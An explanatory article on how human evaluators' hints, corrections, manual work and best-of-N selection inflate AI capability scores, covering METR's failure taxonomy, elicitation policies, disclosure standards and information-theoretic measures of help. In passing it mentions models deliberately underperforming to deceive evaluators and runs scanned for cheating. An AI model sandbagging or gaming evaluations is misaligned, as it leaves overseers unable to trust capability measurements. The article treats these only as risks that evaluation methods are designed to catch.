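# Separating a Model's Capability from the Help Its Human Evaluator Supplies

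## What an evaluator can add to a model's result

Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes, universities and small independent groups test what a model can do by giving it tasks and marking the results. Their findings inform decisions about releasing, buying or restricting the model. During a test, a person usually words the request, chooses the software the model may use, tells it when it has gone wrong and picks the output to report. An *elicitor* is the person or team who prompts, equips, guides or corrects a model to get a result from it. Part of the result then comes from the elicitor, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

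### A session with a planted fault

In an invented case, an engineer has a working 40,000-line program that handles orders for a warehouse. She plants a fault in it that charges roughly one customer in twenty thousand twice. The fault is a race condition in which two copies of the billing routine can both pick up an order before either marks it as paid. She gives the program to a model with a one-line request to find the cause of the double charges and repair it. She will check the repair with tests that the model cannot see. The model reads the code that computes prices, attributes the double charges to a rounding error and changes two lines, but the repair fails the tests.

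The evaluator starts to help by writing, "Look for a race condition." This is a *hint*, which is information about how to solve a particular task, given to the model by someone else. The bug could have been anywhere in the program, and the hint rules out most of the code.

Next she sends a plan with four steps: write a script that produces a double charge on demand, list every place where the program reads an order's status, find two places that can collide, and repair them. This is *decomposition*, splitting a task into subtasks. The plan supplies the steps a solution needs. It also reveals that the fault can be reproduced on demand, which an engineer hunting an unknown fault would not know.

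The model's scripts never trigger the double charge, so the evaluator writes the script herself. *Doing part of the task by hand* is the most obvious contribution, but it is easy to leave out of a later account because it feels like a routine chore.

In a *correction*, the evaluator tells the model that a step is wrong, with or without saying how to fix it. For example, with the script running, the model proposes that one billing routine should wait half a second before it starts. The evaluator says no, because a delay would only make the collision rarer. Even a "no" without the reason would have helped the model. If she objects only to wrong steps, the model can also infer from her silence that the other steps were right.

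Finally she asks for the repair ten times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation, runs the hidden tests on all ten and keeps the one that passes. *Selection* is choosing which attempt, prompt or output counts as the result. If a single attempt succeeds one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even though the model is no better than before. Only someone who can recognise the good attempt benefits from this. An engineer without the hidden tests would have to pick one of the ten repairs at random, which would again give her a one-in-ten chance.

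Her write-up reads: "Model repairs concurrency fault in 40,000-line program." It did, in a sense.

Help is harder to classify in real sessions. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) guided models through a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025-by-2025 grid. They wanted to keep the human prompts generic, such as "check with code" or "try small cases", but at one point the person remarked that 2025 is 45 squared and told the model to concentrate on grids of size 4, 9, 16 and 25. Wu and colleagues concede that this looks specific to the problem, but argue that it can pass as a general heuristic about trying special numbers, such as primes, squares and powers of two. The heuristic is general,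 but their argument is only partly convincing because the person also chose squares from that list, which suited this problem in particular. Help of that kind is *task-specific information*, which is useful only for the task under test and can be measured in bits using information theory.

An elicitor may also supply help without noticing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that stamped out answers to sums while his trainer unknowingly cued him by exhaling. The paper describes a similar problem in attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and when he played back the videos, he saw the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for.

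In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) extended this worry to language models. A person who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until it appears may be steering the model while it merely guesses. He proposed asking whether the prompts add knowledge of the problem or only urge the model to try again, and who certifies the final answer. Later models have made his broader conclusion, that such systems retrieve rather than reason, out of date, but his questions have held up better. They are awkward for the engineer, who planted the fault, named it and ran the tests.

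### Why evaluators help at all

An evaluator who sends a one-line request and marks the answer without helping is still choosing the test conditions, and often choosing poor ones. A language model on its own produces text, so without access to a command line it can write a script but cannot run it. On a long job, it may also lose track of what it tried an hour ago unless some software keeps notes for it.

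*Elicitation* is the work people do after training to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage strategic thinking, tools such as a Python interpreter or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The list also includes the *scaffold*, or harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. For the warehouse program, a scaffold might let the model open files, run the code, save notes and keep revising until its own tests pass.

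Evaluators do all this because a model may have a *latent capability*, an ability it has but does not show under default use. Someone who tests only the default will miss it, but a customer or criminal who tries harder may find it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, therefore define capabilities as what a person or system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. Careful evaluators word their findings accordingly. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used only one type of scaffold and presents its results as a conservative lower bound, because a purpose-built scaffold can change the same model's score on the same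 benchmark.

Elicitation overlaps with the engineer's five kinds of help, since both include choosing the best of several answers. They differ in whether the help would have been the same for a different task. For any program, a scaffold can run the model's own tests and keep the version that passes, with nobody watching. The engineer chose using tests she had written based on a fault she already knew about.

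This leaves a disagreement about the word "latent". Wu and colleagues hold that leading models already have the knowledge that hard problems require, and lack only a sense of how and when to apply it. The model in the invented session could no doubt have defined a race condition if asked, but that doesn't show it could have found one, because much of debugging skill is suspecting the right thing. An evaluator can check this by replacing the hint with an instruction that would suit any fault, such as "list the kinds of error that could cause this symptom and test each". If the model now succeeds, it had the ability, and the instruction can go into the scaffold for next time. If it still needs the words "race condition", the engineer probably supplied the judgement, though some other general instruction might have worked.

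### Two opposite errors

An evaluator can overstate a model's capability by crediting it with what its user knew. Suppose the warehouse manager reads the engineer's write-up and lets the model repair live billing code with nobody checking. The model gets no hint, plan or answer key for the next fault, a rounding error, and its faulty repair makes customers pay the wrong amount. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists hasty deployment and reliance on insufficiently verified systems among the consequences of overestimating AI.

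The opposite error is to miss an ability because nobody drew it out. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether the same model can find faults that attackers could exploit. The team sends one bare request per program, sees the model fail, and advises the company to release it without extra safeguards. An attacker with a decent scaffold then gets the model to find such faults. The same guidelines list complacency, underinvestment in safety, and missed beneficial uses as consequences of this error.

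An understated result can spread well beyond the original study. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study in which researchers test a small, cheap model with no examples in the prompt, no tools and no web search. The researchers conclude in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails", and doctors and regulators cite it. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the claim leaves out the test configuration.

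If evaluators remove all help, the score tends to understate what the model can do, but if they keep helping until something works, the score tends to include their own contribution. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* because they favour long real-world tasks in which people may step in. An agent (a model that takes actions through software) may get stuck on a CAPTCHA, a refusal on policy grounds or a crashed server, which have little to do with the ability being tested. A person who clears the obstacle learns how far the agent can get in good conditions, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this also blurs the line between the agent's accomplishment and the human's.

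The result then depends heavily on what counts as an obstacle. METR, a non-profit that tests how much models can do unaided, warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that its protocol may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. The engineer could easily have told herself that the failing script was a set-up problem. Published rules on permitted help exist partly to take that decision away from the person who wants the test to succeed.

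### Three questions that sound alike

An evaluator can ask what the model does alone, what a given person achieves with it, or what a more skilled person could achieve with it. The answers may differ widely for the same model on the same task.

The *model-alone score* measures how well a model performs without human help after the task is stated. A firm that wants to leave the model working overnight needs this figure. The model may use a scaffold, provided nobody used knowledge of the answer to design it.

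*Uplift* is the change in people's performance caused by access to a model, compared with a stated control condition. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen specialists who run such comparisons, usually as randomised trials. One of them pointed out that the control is always relative to something. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so "without the model" never means without any help from software. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because the change can also be zero or negative. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the British institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next.

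Neither figure measures what more skilled users could do. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how good users are at a task with AI now and how good they would be a few years after a launch, once they had practised. Another expected a complete novice to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools. The later performance may be what matters when deciding whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute adds that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford.

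Whether a hint contaminates a result therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. If an engineer who has never seen the fault tells the model she suspects a race condition, her hint spoils a test of the model alone, but it is a legitimate part of a test of what skilled engineers achieve with the model. A hint taken from the answer key doesn't help answer any of the three questions, because no customer or attacker has the key.

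### Four conditions

Answering the questions separately takes more than one measurement. Suppose a colleague plants faults in twenty programs and tells nobody what they are. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | Who works on the programs | Faults repaired, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A standard automatic code checker, with no engineer and no model | 1 |
| Person alone | An engineer with her usual tools | 8 |
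| Model alone | The model in its scaffold, with no help after the task statement | 11 |
| Both | The engineer working with the model | 13 |

The first row records what ordinary software or luck would have delivered anyway, so that neither the engineer nor the model gets credit for it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the score in this row would be about 25 per cent.

The engineer repairs five more faults with the model than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls such a gain human augmentation, and uses the term human-AI synergy only when the pair beats both the person alone and the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, measure synergy by subtracting the better of the two solo results from the pair's result, which here gives 13 minus 11, or two faults. Because the model does better alone than the engineer in this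 example, those two faults are also what the engineer adds to the model's result.

If the pair repaired ten faults instead of thirteen, the engineer would still repair two more with the model than without it, and researchers who never tested the model alone would report a success. But the model alone would have repaired one more than the pair. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues urge researchers to measure how the human and the model each perform alone.

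The comparison is valid only if all four conditions use the same kind of task, time limit and marking. A person who has already repaired a fault alone cannot approach it fresh with the model's help, so evaluators need separate groups of people or separate sets of programs. Even then, the table does not show how much credit the engineer and the model each deserve for the 13 repairs. Some faults were within reach of both, so the separate scores of 8 and 11 add up to more than 13, and dividing the credit requires a formula.

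If the engineer from the opening session, who planted the fault herself, had planted all twenty faults in the table, she would repair all twenty both alone and with the model. The pair would get a perfect score even if the model could do nothing.

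## Published rules on which help may count as the model's own

In 2024, METR published the most complete early set of rules on permitted help, for tests of whether a model can finish long tasks on its own. METR released the rules with a suite of tasks, some software and an example protocol, and labelled the collection a "beta", version 0.1.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR wanted a score that reflected what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without making every evaluator do that work first, so it has evaluators examine why the model fails. They first give the model basic equipment: some fine-tuning (extra training) in following instructions and using tools, a command line whose output it can read, space to reason in writing, and a way to keep track of long jobs. They then run the tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures.

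A *spurious failure* has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix would prevent it on almost any task. Examples include a refusal on ethical grounds and a scaffold bug that cuts off half the instructions. A *real failure* has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, or struggle to use something it read much earlier. METR calls a failure a *tradeoff* if an easy fix would work for the current task but might hurt performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may reach its limit on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but could ruin its work on the next.

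Bad habits are hard to classify as spurious or real failures, so METR adds some tests for them. A habit is spurious only if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot and correct it, GPT-4 can learn to spot it, and it recurs in the same direction. The warehouse model's theory about rounding errors fails the first test, because nobody could correct it without understanding the program. It was therefore a real failure, and under these rules the evaluator should not have corrected it.

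Evaluators use one set of tasks, the development suite, to improve the prompts, the scaffold and the training, and another, the test suite, to produce the reported score. They stop making improvements once no spurious failures remain and they have either dealt with every major type of failure or fixed the five biggest causes and found new ones still appearing. On the test suite, they leave real failures alone. If a failure is spurious, they may fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the failure and let the model carry on from that point, or count the run as a success. They can either patch tradeoffs wherever they appear, or fix them as well as possible during development and accept any that turn up in the test.

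These remedies require very different amounts of trust. In a rerun, the model does the whole task, while a patch means a person has done a small part of it. A run that the evaluator simply counts as a success may show almost nothing about the model's ability. For example, if the model refuses in its first sentence to touch billing code, the run doesn't show whether it can find the fault. Counting a run as a success makes most sense when the model finished the work and the grading was wrong.

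METR is also inconsistent about real failures. In its summary, it tells evaluators not to correct these failures on the test suite, but in its step-by-step version, it lets them "decide to patch over" a real failure on both suites, as long as they decide during development. An evaluator who patched such a failure would add her own ability to the score.

The guidelines deliberately favor high scores because METR wrote them for dangerous capabilities, where a developer may be glad of a low score. METR therefore treats a score that drops significantly after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. Its checklist for outside reviewers covers the runs that evaluators counted as failures. Evaluators who suspect a spurious success, such as a bug that rewards a wrong answer, face a stricter rule. They should alter and rerun the task only if the code has a clear bug or a fresh human baseline shows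 that the task has become much easier. The warehouse manager, who is choosing a model to run unsupervised on live billing code, would want nearly the reverse, with the reviewer checking the successes first.

When METR published these rules, it had not yet run a full evaluation using them or tested whether its three kinds of failure are distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

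### Facts for every task and hints for one

METR also distinguishes spurious from real failures when a model lacks knowledge. If the model lacks a few facts that would help on any task, the failure is spurious and the evaluator may supply them. METR's examples include the current date, how the scaffold works and what language models tend to be good and bad at. If the model lacks a fact or a piece of advice specific to one task, the failure is real. The working test is whether one piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would have filled the gap.

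Under this test, an evaluator may supply today's date but not the hint "look for a race condition". The test is harder to apply when a hint is phrased as general advice. Suppose the evaluator adds this sentence to every prompt: "If two processes share data, check whether both can act on it before either records that it has." If most of the twenty planted faults are race conditions, the sentence nearly gives away the answers, and a development suite with the same mix of faults wouldn't expose the problem. On METR's own suite, where the tasks range from repairing a server to building a program that plays a board game, the sentence would hardly matter. Whether advice is general therefore depends on the range of tasks. It is safest if someone who has not seen the test tasks writes the standing advice.

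METR's rules conflict when the people who set the human baseline had local knowledge that the model could not get. Suppose the engineers all knew that the warehouse runs two copies of its billing routine, because everyone in the office knows it. This fact is useful for only one task, so by METR's line its absence is a real failure. But METR also lists "task bugs", which are always spurious, and these include information that people used implicitly and the agent could not get, such as something that narrows the range of possible solutions, as a hint does. The bug list gives the better answer, because a comparison with people is unfair unless both sides start with the same information. The evaluator should put the fact in the task statement and rerun the task, but she still may not pass on what she knows only because she planted the fault.

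The last difficulty is that the timing of help can reveal whether an answer is right. METR counts a failure as spurious when the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left, and suggests that the scaffold remind it to check. A reminder sent before every submission carries no information about the answer, but if the engineer types the same words only when she can see that the repair is wrong, she is correcting the model. METR's test does not rule this out because it covers only the content of the help, and the permission to patch a failure and continue would allow it. The rule should also require that whoever or whatever sends the help not know whether the model is right.

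### What METR has changed

Evaluators make fewer such judgements under METR's more recent practice. METR now mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long skilled people take to do the tasks the model can complete. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the two scaffolds METR uses for most of these measurements. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR has not tuned either scaffold to a particular family of models, whereas its 2024 guidelines told evaluators to use whichever version performed best.

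Using general scaffolds could have made models look weaker than they are, because developers put a lot of work into scaffolds for their own models. To check, METR ran two models from 2025 in their makers' coding products: Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex. It then resampled the results at random many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Because Claude Code might have needed more tokens, METR raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. The general scaffolds don't seem to have held these two models back much.

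Nobody helps the model during a run. In 2024, METR would have counted all of its remaining interventions as repairs of spurious failures. The software shows the model how many tokens it has left and retries requests that time out, and METR re-scored some correct answers that the grading code had rejected over spaces or line breaks. To catch inflated scores, METR now also has a language model scan every run for cheating and a person review what it flags. But in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

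### How much elicitation to do

Besides rules on repairs, evaluators need a policy on how hard to try to elicit a model's best performance. The simplest is to do no special elicitation. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) chose this policy for a public collection of more than seventy tests, described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They point out that the best technique differs from model to model and that nobody has the computing power to try them all. If a team tunes the prompts for each model separately, a gap between two scores may reflect the team's skill or the hours it spent. Using one plain prompt for every model avoids this and lets anyone repeat the comparison. The resulting score is also more relevant to a buyer who will use the model much as it comes.

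The same prompt may help one model more than another, a weakness that Abbas and colleagues concede and accept for the sake of consistency. They also can't avoid repairs. Because a broken tool would lower the scores, they have people read the logs to confirm that leading models or humans can complete the tasks.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always mark answers the same way. They need to use the same prompts and settings only when the purpose of the evaluation calls for it, because testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it shows little about what it could do with a better prompt.

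The argument for eliciting as much capability as possible is that others may get more out of a model after its release. METR notes that thieves, a company's own staff or the users of an openly published model may retrain it, and that many people will try many approaches on a widely available model. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is harder to hide from an evaluator who is trying to make it succeed. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying the computing power used in training by between five and twenty. A company usually cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them, so underestimating the model's capability can do lasting harm.

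Evaluators can always try one more way to raise a score, so METR's companion protocol proposes a stopping test based on whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve it. METR accepts that a team trying a hundred strategies might find a large gain within a week by luck, so evaluators need only declare that they know of no easy way to get one. A scaffold tuned for weeks on similar tasks may also contain much of what its builders know about them, so a policy that allows such tuning needs the strictest ban on task-specific help. The International Network recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another that nobody has looked at, which also limits the statistical bias from trying many prompts.

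A third policy is to elicit the model's capabilities as well as a specified user or attacker could. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different resources. It points out that knowing a field helps an attacker both write the prompt and judge the output. An evaluator standing in for an experienced programmer may therefore correct the model and choose among its attempts, as long as she works without the answer key, but the resulting score should not be reported as the model's own.

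Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a capability test can set an upper limit on risk. The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for, so the evaluator compares the two groups' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. They can't match the whole open-source community, which keeps inventing better scaffolds after the test ends. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to the results. The argument is convincing for lone attackers, but if the model's weights are published, the limit holds only until methods improve.

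European rules combine the second and third policies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary for companies that build general-purpose AI models. Its passages on elicitation apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign the Code promise at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of evaluators drawing out too little and of the model deceiving them, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Their elicitation must at least match the skсills of the misusers in each risk scenario and the setting in which the companies expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

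The second of them affects how a test should be designed. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act cites the paragraph among the provisions that cover a model's use as an agent, so a company that plans to sell an agent can't rely on a test in which the model only answers questions. Human involvement also matters. METR notes that users of Claude Code and Codex often check in on the work, whereas its own tests run unattended. An unattended test may set the wrong conditions for a customer who does check in.

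The Code does not define how skilled a misuser is, so each company sets the skill level in its own risk scenarios. By contrast, its glossary describes the outsiders who might try to steal a model as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. The Code suggests at least twenty business days for most evaluations and calls for enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the capability estimate. Its elicitation provisions contain no matching instruction about help that raises the estimate. That error falls under a general requirement that results be accurate and free of methodological flaws, which an evaluator could nominally satisfy without counting the hints she gave.

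### What evaluators have to disclose

Readers can only judge the help a model received if the evaluators report it. In its checklist, the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to start from a proper baseline, run a pilot study and record results in a common format, including experiments that did not work. Colleagues can then see from the failed prompts on record how researchers selected among prompts. But this reporting is internal, and the Institute does not mention any record of hints, corrections or work done by hand in its public summary.

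The International Network draws on that protocol and asks for more. Evaluators should document every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, record which settings they discarded, and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. Readers of those logs would see any hint or four-step plan in the engineer's own words. But the guidance covers automatically marked tests and leaves out most cases in which a person intervenes partway through.

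*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for public reports, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers what developers publish about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. At a minimum, a developer must list its elicitation methods for each test, briefly stating how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and which tools and scaffold it provided. For full credit, it must also describe how it designed the prompts, give examples if possible, and state the limits on time and tokens. The developer may leave out sensitive details if an independent body vouches for them.

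The table applies these requirements to the five kinds of help in the warehouse session.

| Kind of help | International Network | McCaslin and colleagues, minimum | McCaslin and colleagues, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Visible in the logged prompts | Easily lost in a brief description | Visible if the report prints that prompt |
| Decomposition | Visible in the logged prompts | Named as a method at most | Described, but the steps may be missing |
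| Part of the task done by hand | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Correction | Visible if the evaluator sent it as a prompt | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Selection | Discarded settings and the scoring rule | Choosing the best of several answers | The same, in more detail |

The published standards best cover selection among a model's outputs, because benchmark testers already have names for it, such as "best-of-N". They are least clear on work done by hand, because they are written for tests in which the model answers and people only set up and mark the test. It is not obvious how they apply to an evaluator who writes the script herself.

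McCaslin and colleagues illustrate full disclosure with text from an invented company that gives its model a lot of help. The company generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. It gives the model further attempts, with different wording, at questions where it scored badly. It also breaks complex laboratory protocols into sequential questions. The company discloses all of this, and STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting. But an attacker would not have the scores needed to pick the best answer. A reader also can't tell how much the sequential questions gave away without seeing them.

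The same invented report compares scores under different conditions, which is more useful than a list of methods. The model averages 47.3 per cent with standard elicitation and 52.6 per cent with more scaffolding. It reaches 63.7 per cent when the time and token limits are also raised and only the best of five answers is counted. Because the last step changes two things, readers can't tell how many of the extra 11.1 points came from picking the best answer. A row with the higher limits and the average of five answers would have separated the two effects.

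Actual reports vary in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the disclosures of eight companies with the European Code's elicitation provisions. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in the cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results in some tests on weapons of mass destruction. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so readers can tell that successes were selected from several attempts. Neither entry would show whether an evaluator had put a hint in a prompt or corrected the model.

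*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details privately with selected outside bodies, such as government safety institutes. Under the European Code, a company can securely give the EU's AI Office its test data, code and elicitation techniques to show that its evaluations are reproducible. The office could then find a hint that the public report leaves out.

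Outside evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. To avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence that it could not discuss. These disclosures are considerably better than none, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot examine it to choose among them.

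## Measuring supplied information in bits

The hint "look for a race condition" in the log of the warehouse session shows that the engineer helped, but not how much of the problem she solved. Information theory provides a unit for measuring this, the *bit*, which is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the fault is equally likely to be any of eight kinds, a hint that names the kind carries 3 bits, because three halvings reduce eight possibilities to one. For K equally likely possibilities, a hint that identifies the right one carries log₂ K bits.

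### The most that a hint can give away

Suppose the evaluator always picks her hint from a list of K messages, which somebody wrote before seeing the tasks, and the model succeeds with probability p when it gets the right message. If the scaffold instead picks a message uniformly at random, it picks the right one with probability 1/K. Successes after a wrong message can only raise the total, so the model succeeds without the evaluator with probability at least p/K.

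If there are eight possible hints and the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the right one, it will succeed at least 10 per cent of the time with a hint picked at random. The scaffold can do better by trying all eight, each in a fresh copy of the program. One of those runs has the right hint, so the chance that at least one run succeeds is no lower than 80 per cent. An attacker could do this without an engineer, as long as he has the list of hints and can tell which run worked. A safety team would therefore be wrong to dismiss the hinted success as the engineer's doing.

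A message that the evaluator would send regardless of the task carries zero bits, because K is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0. METR's rule on standing advice allows this kind of help, and the rule and the calculation share a weakness. If the engineer wrote the advice with the planted faults in mind, K is only nominally 1.

The same reasoning covers selection and correction. Choosing one of ten attempts supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so it can multiply the success rate by at most ten. In the warehouse session, the rate rose from 10 per cent to about 65. Ten yes-or-no replies can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. If coin flips replace the evaluator's replies, they will match the replies she would have given in an average of one session in 1,024, and in those sessions the model will do as well as it would with her. If its success rate with her is p, its success rate with the coin is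 therefore at least p/1,024.

The bound stops being useful when the evaluator can type free text. The engineer's four-step plan is one of a vast number of messages she could have typed, so p/K is practically zero. The bound therefore can't rule out that the plan solved the problem, though it doesn't show that it did. An evaluator who wants a meaningful limit on her contribution can restrict herself to a short menu of replies and count them. The menu has to include silence, because silence also signals to the model that it should carry on.

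### What a hint saves

Counting the possible messages gives an upper limit on the information a hint can supply. Evaluators can measure the hint's actual effect by comparing success rates with and without it. Suppose the model repairs the fault in one attempt out of 64 without the hint and in one out of two with it. The expected number of attempts before a success is 1 divided by the success rate, so it falls from 64 to 2. This is a reduction by a factor of 32, or 2⁵, so the hint saved 5 bits.

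The hint raised the success rate from 1/64 to 1/2, a gain of 5 bits, although naming one of eight kinds of fault supplies only 3. The gain was larger because the unaided model kept looking for rounding errors instead of going through the eight kinds. If the scaffold instead lists all eight and picks one at random for each attempt, it picks the right kind one time in eight, and the model then succeeds half the time, for an overall success rate of at least 1/16. The rise from 1/64 to 1/16 is worth 2 bits and comes from a general instruction that would suit any fault. The remaining gain, at most 3 bits, came from the engineer. This middle condition takes little effort to run, and it lets an evaluator separate the effect of elicitation from that of task-specific information, which the unaided and hinted scores can't do.

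The conversion into bits assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Without the hidden tests, the hint would do far more for the engineer than save attempts. The conversion therefore suits software with good tests better than a laboratory protocol, where checking a single attempt may take weeks.

The number of bits a hint supplies also depends on the model. A model that always begins by looking for race conditions gains nothing from being told to look for them, so nobody can publish a single table of bit values for hints that applies to every model.

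The number of bits a hint saves can't be computed when no unaided attempt succeeds, because the calculation divides by the unaided success rate. A hundred failures in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. If a hint then raises the success rate to one half, it saved at least 4 bits, but it may have saved 40. Evaluators usually have this problem on the hardest tasks, where they most want to know the number.

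The savings from separate hints also don't simply add up. If the repair requires knowing both places where the program can collide, a hint giving either place alone may save nothing, while the two hints together save 5 bits. Dividing those 5 bits between the hints requires another rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

### Excess description length

When developers fine-tune a model on worked examples and its score rises, the model may have learned a new skill, or the training may only have brought out one it already had. The score before training may not distinguish these cases, because it can be zero whether the ability is latent or missing. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose to tell them apart by counting the bits of reusable information that the model absorbs.

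They explain the count with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, called labels, while Bob has only the questions. Alice wants to send Bob as little as possible and still have him end up with the same trained model as hers. The finished model has billions of parameters, or weights, so she sends the labels instead.

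For each question, Alice encodes the label using the model's current predictions. A good code uses shorter strings for likelier labels, and a label to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. This is also the model's *loss* on that label, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Bob decodes the label, and both train their copies of the model on it, so they start the next question with slightly better models. In total, the number of bits Alice sends equals the sum of the model's losses on the labels, each measured before the model trained on that label.

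Part of that sum is not reusable knowledge. Even the finished model will be somewhat surprised by new labels, and its average loss on fresh test questions measures how much. Donoway and colleagues subtract this remainder once for each of the n training examples. The result is the *excess description length*, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second label before the model trains on that one, and so on. L is the final model's average loss on the test questions. A hypothetical case with four examples shows the calculation.

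| Example | Probability of the right label before training on it | Loss in bits | Loss minus final test loss of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 |

Alice sends 10 bits, of which 4 are the remainder, so the EDL is 6 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the first example.

The EDL is zero when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the roll of an eight-sided die chooses every label. Each label then takes 3 bits to encode, however long the training lasts, and the final test loss is also 3 bits, so subtracting it leaves zero. The model may have memorised every label it saw, but that doesn't help it with a new question.

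EDL also depends on how the developers train the model. Smaller training steps can change the sum by keeping the early losses high for longer, so comparisons have to use the same training procedure throughout. EDL can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse on new questions. Some of the bits may concern only the format of an answer, such as writing "The answer is" before a number, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

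They expect elicitation and teaching to differ in how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When the model already has the skill, the first examples carry most of the information, so the EDL per example falls from the start. When the model lacks the skill, it can rise first. They illustrate this with a task made up of separate facts, each of which the model must see at least once. While most of the facts are missing, the test loss stays high, and subtracting it removes nearly all the bits Alice sent. As the model covers more facts, the test loss falls and more of her bits count. In this toy model, the EDL per example peaks when there are about 1.8 times as many examples as facts, then declines because later examples repeat earlier ones. Real skills don't divide into equal facts, but experimenters can look for the same rise and fall.

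### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

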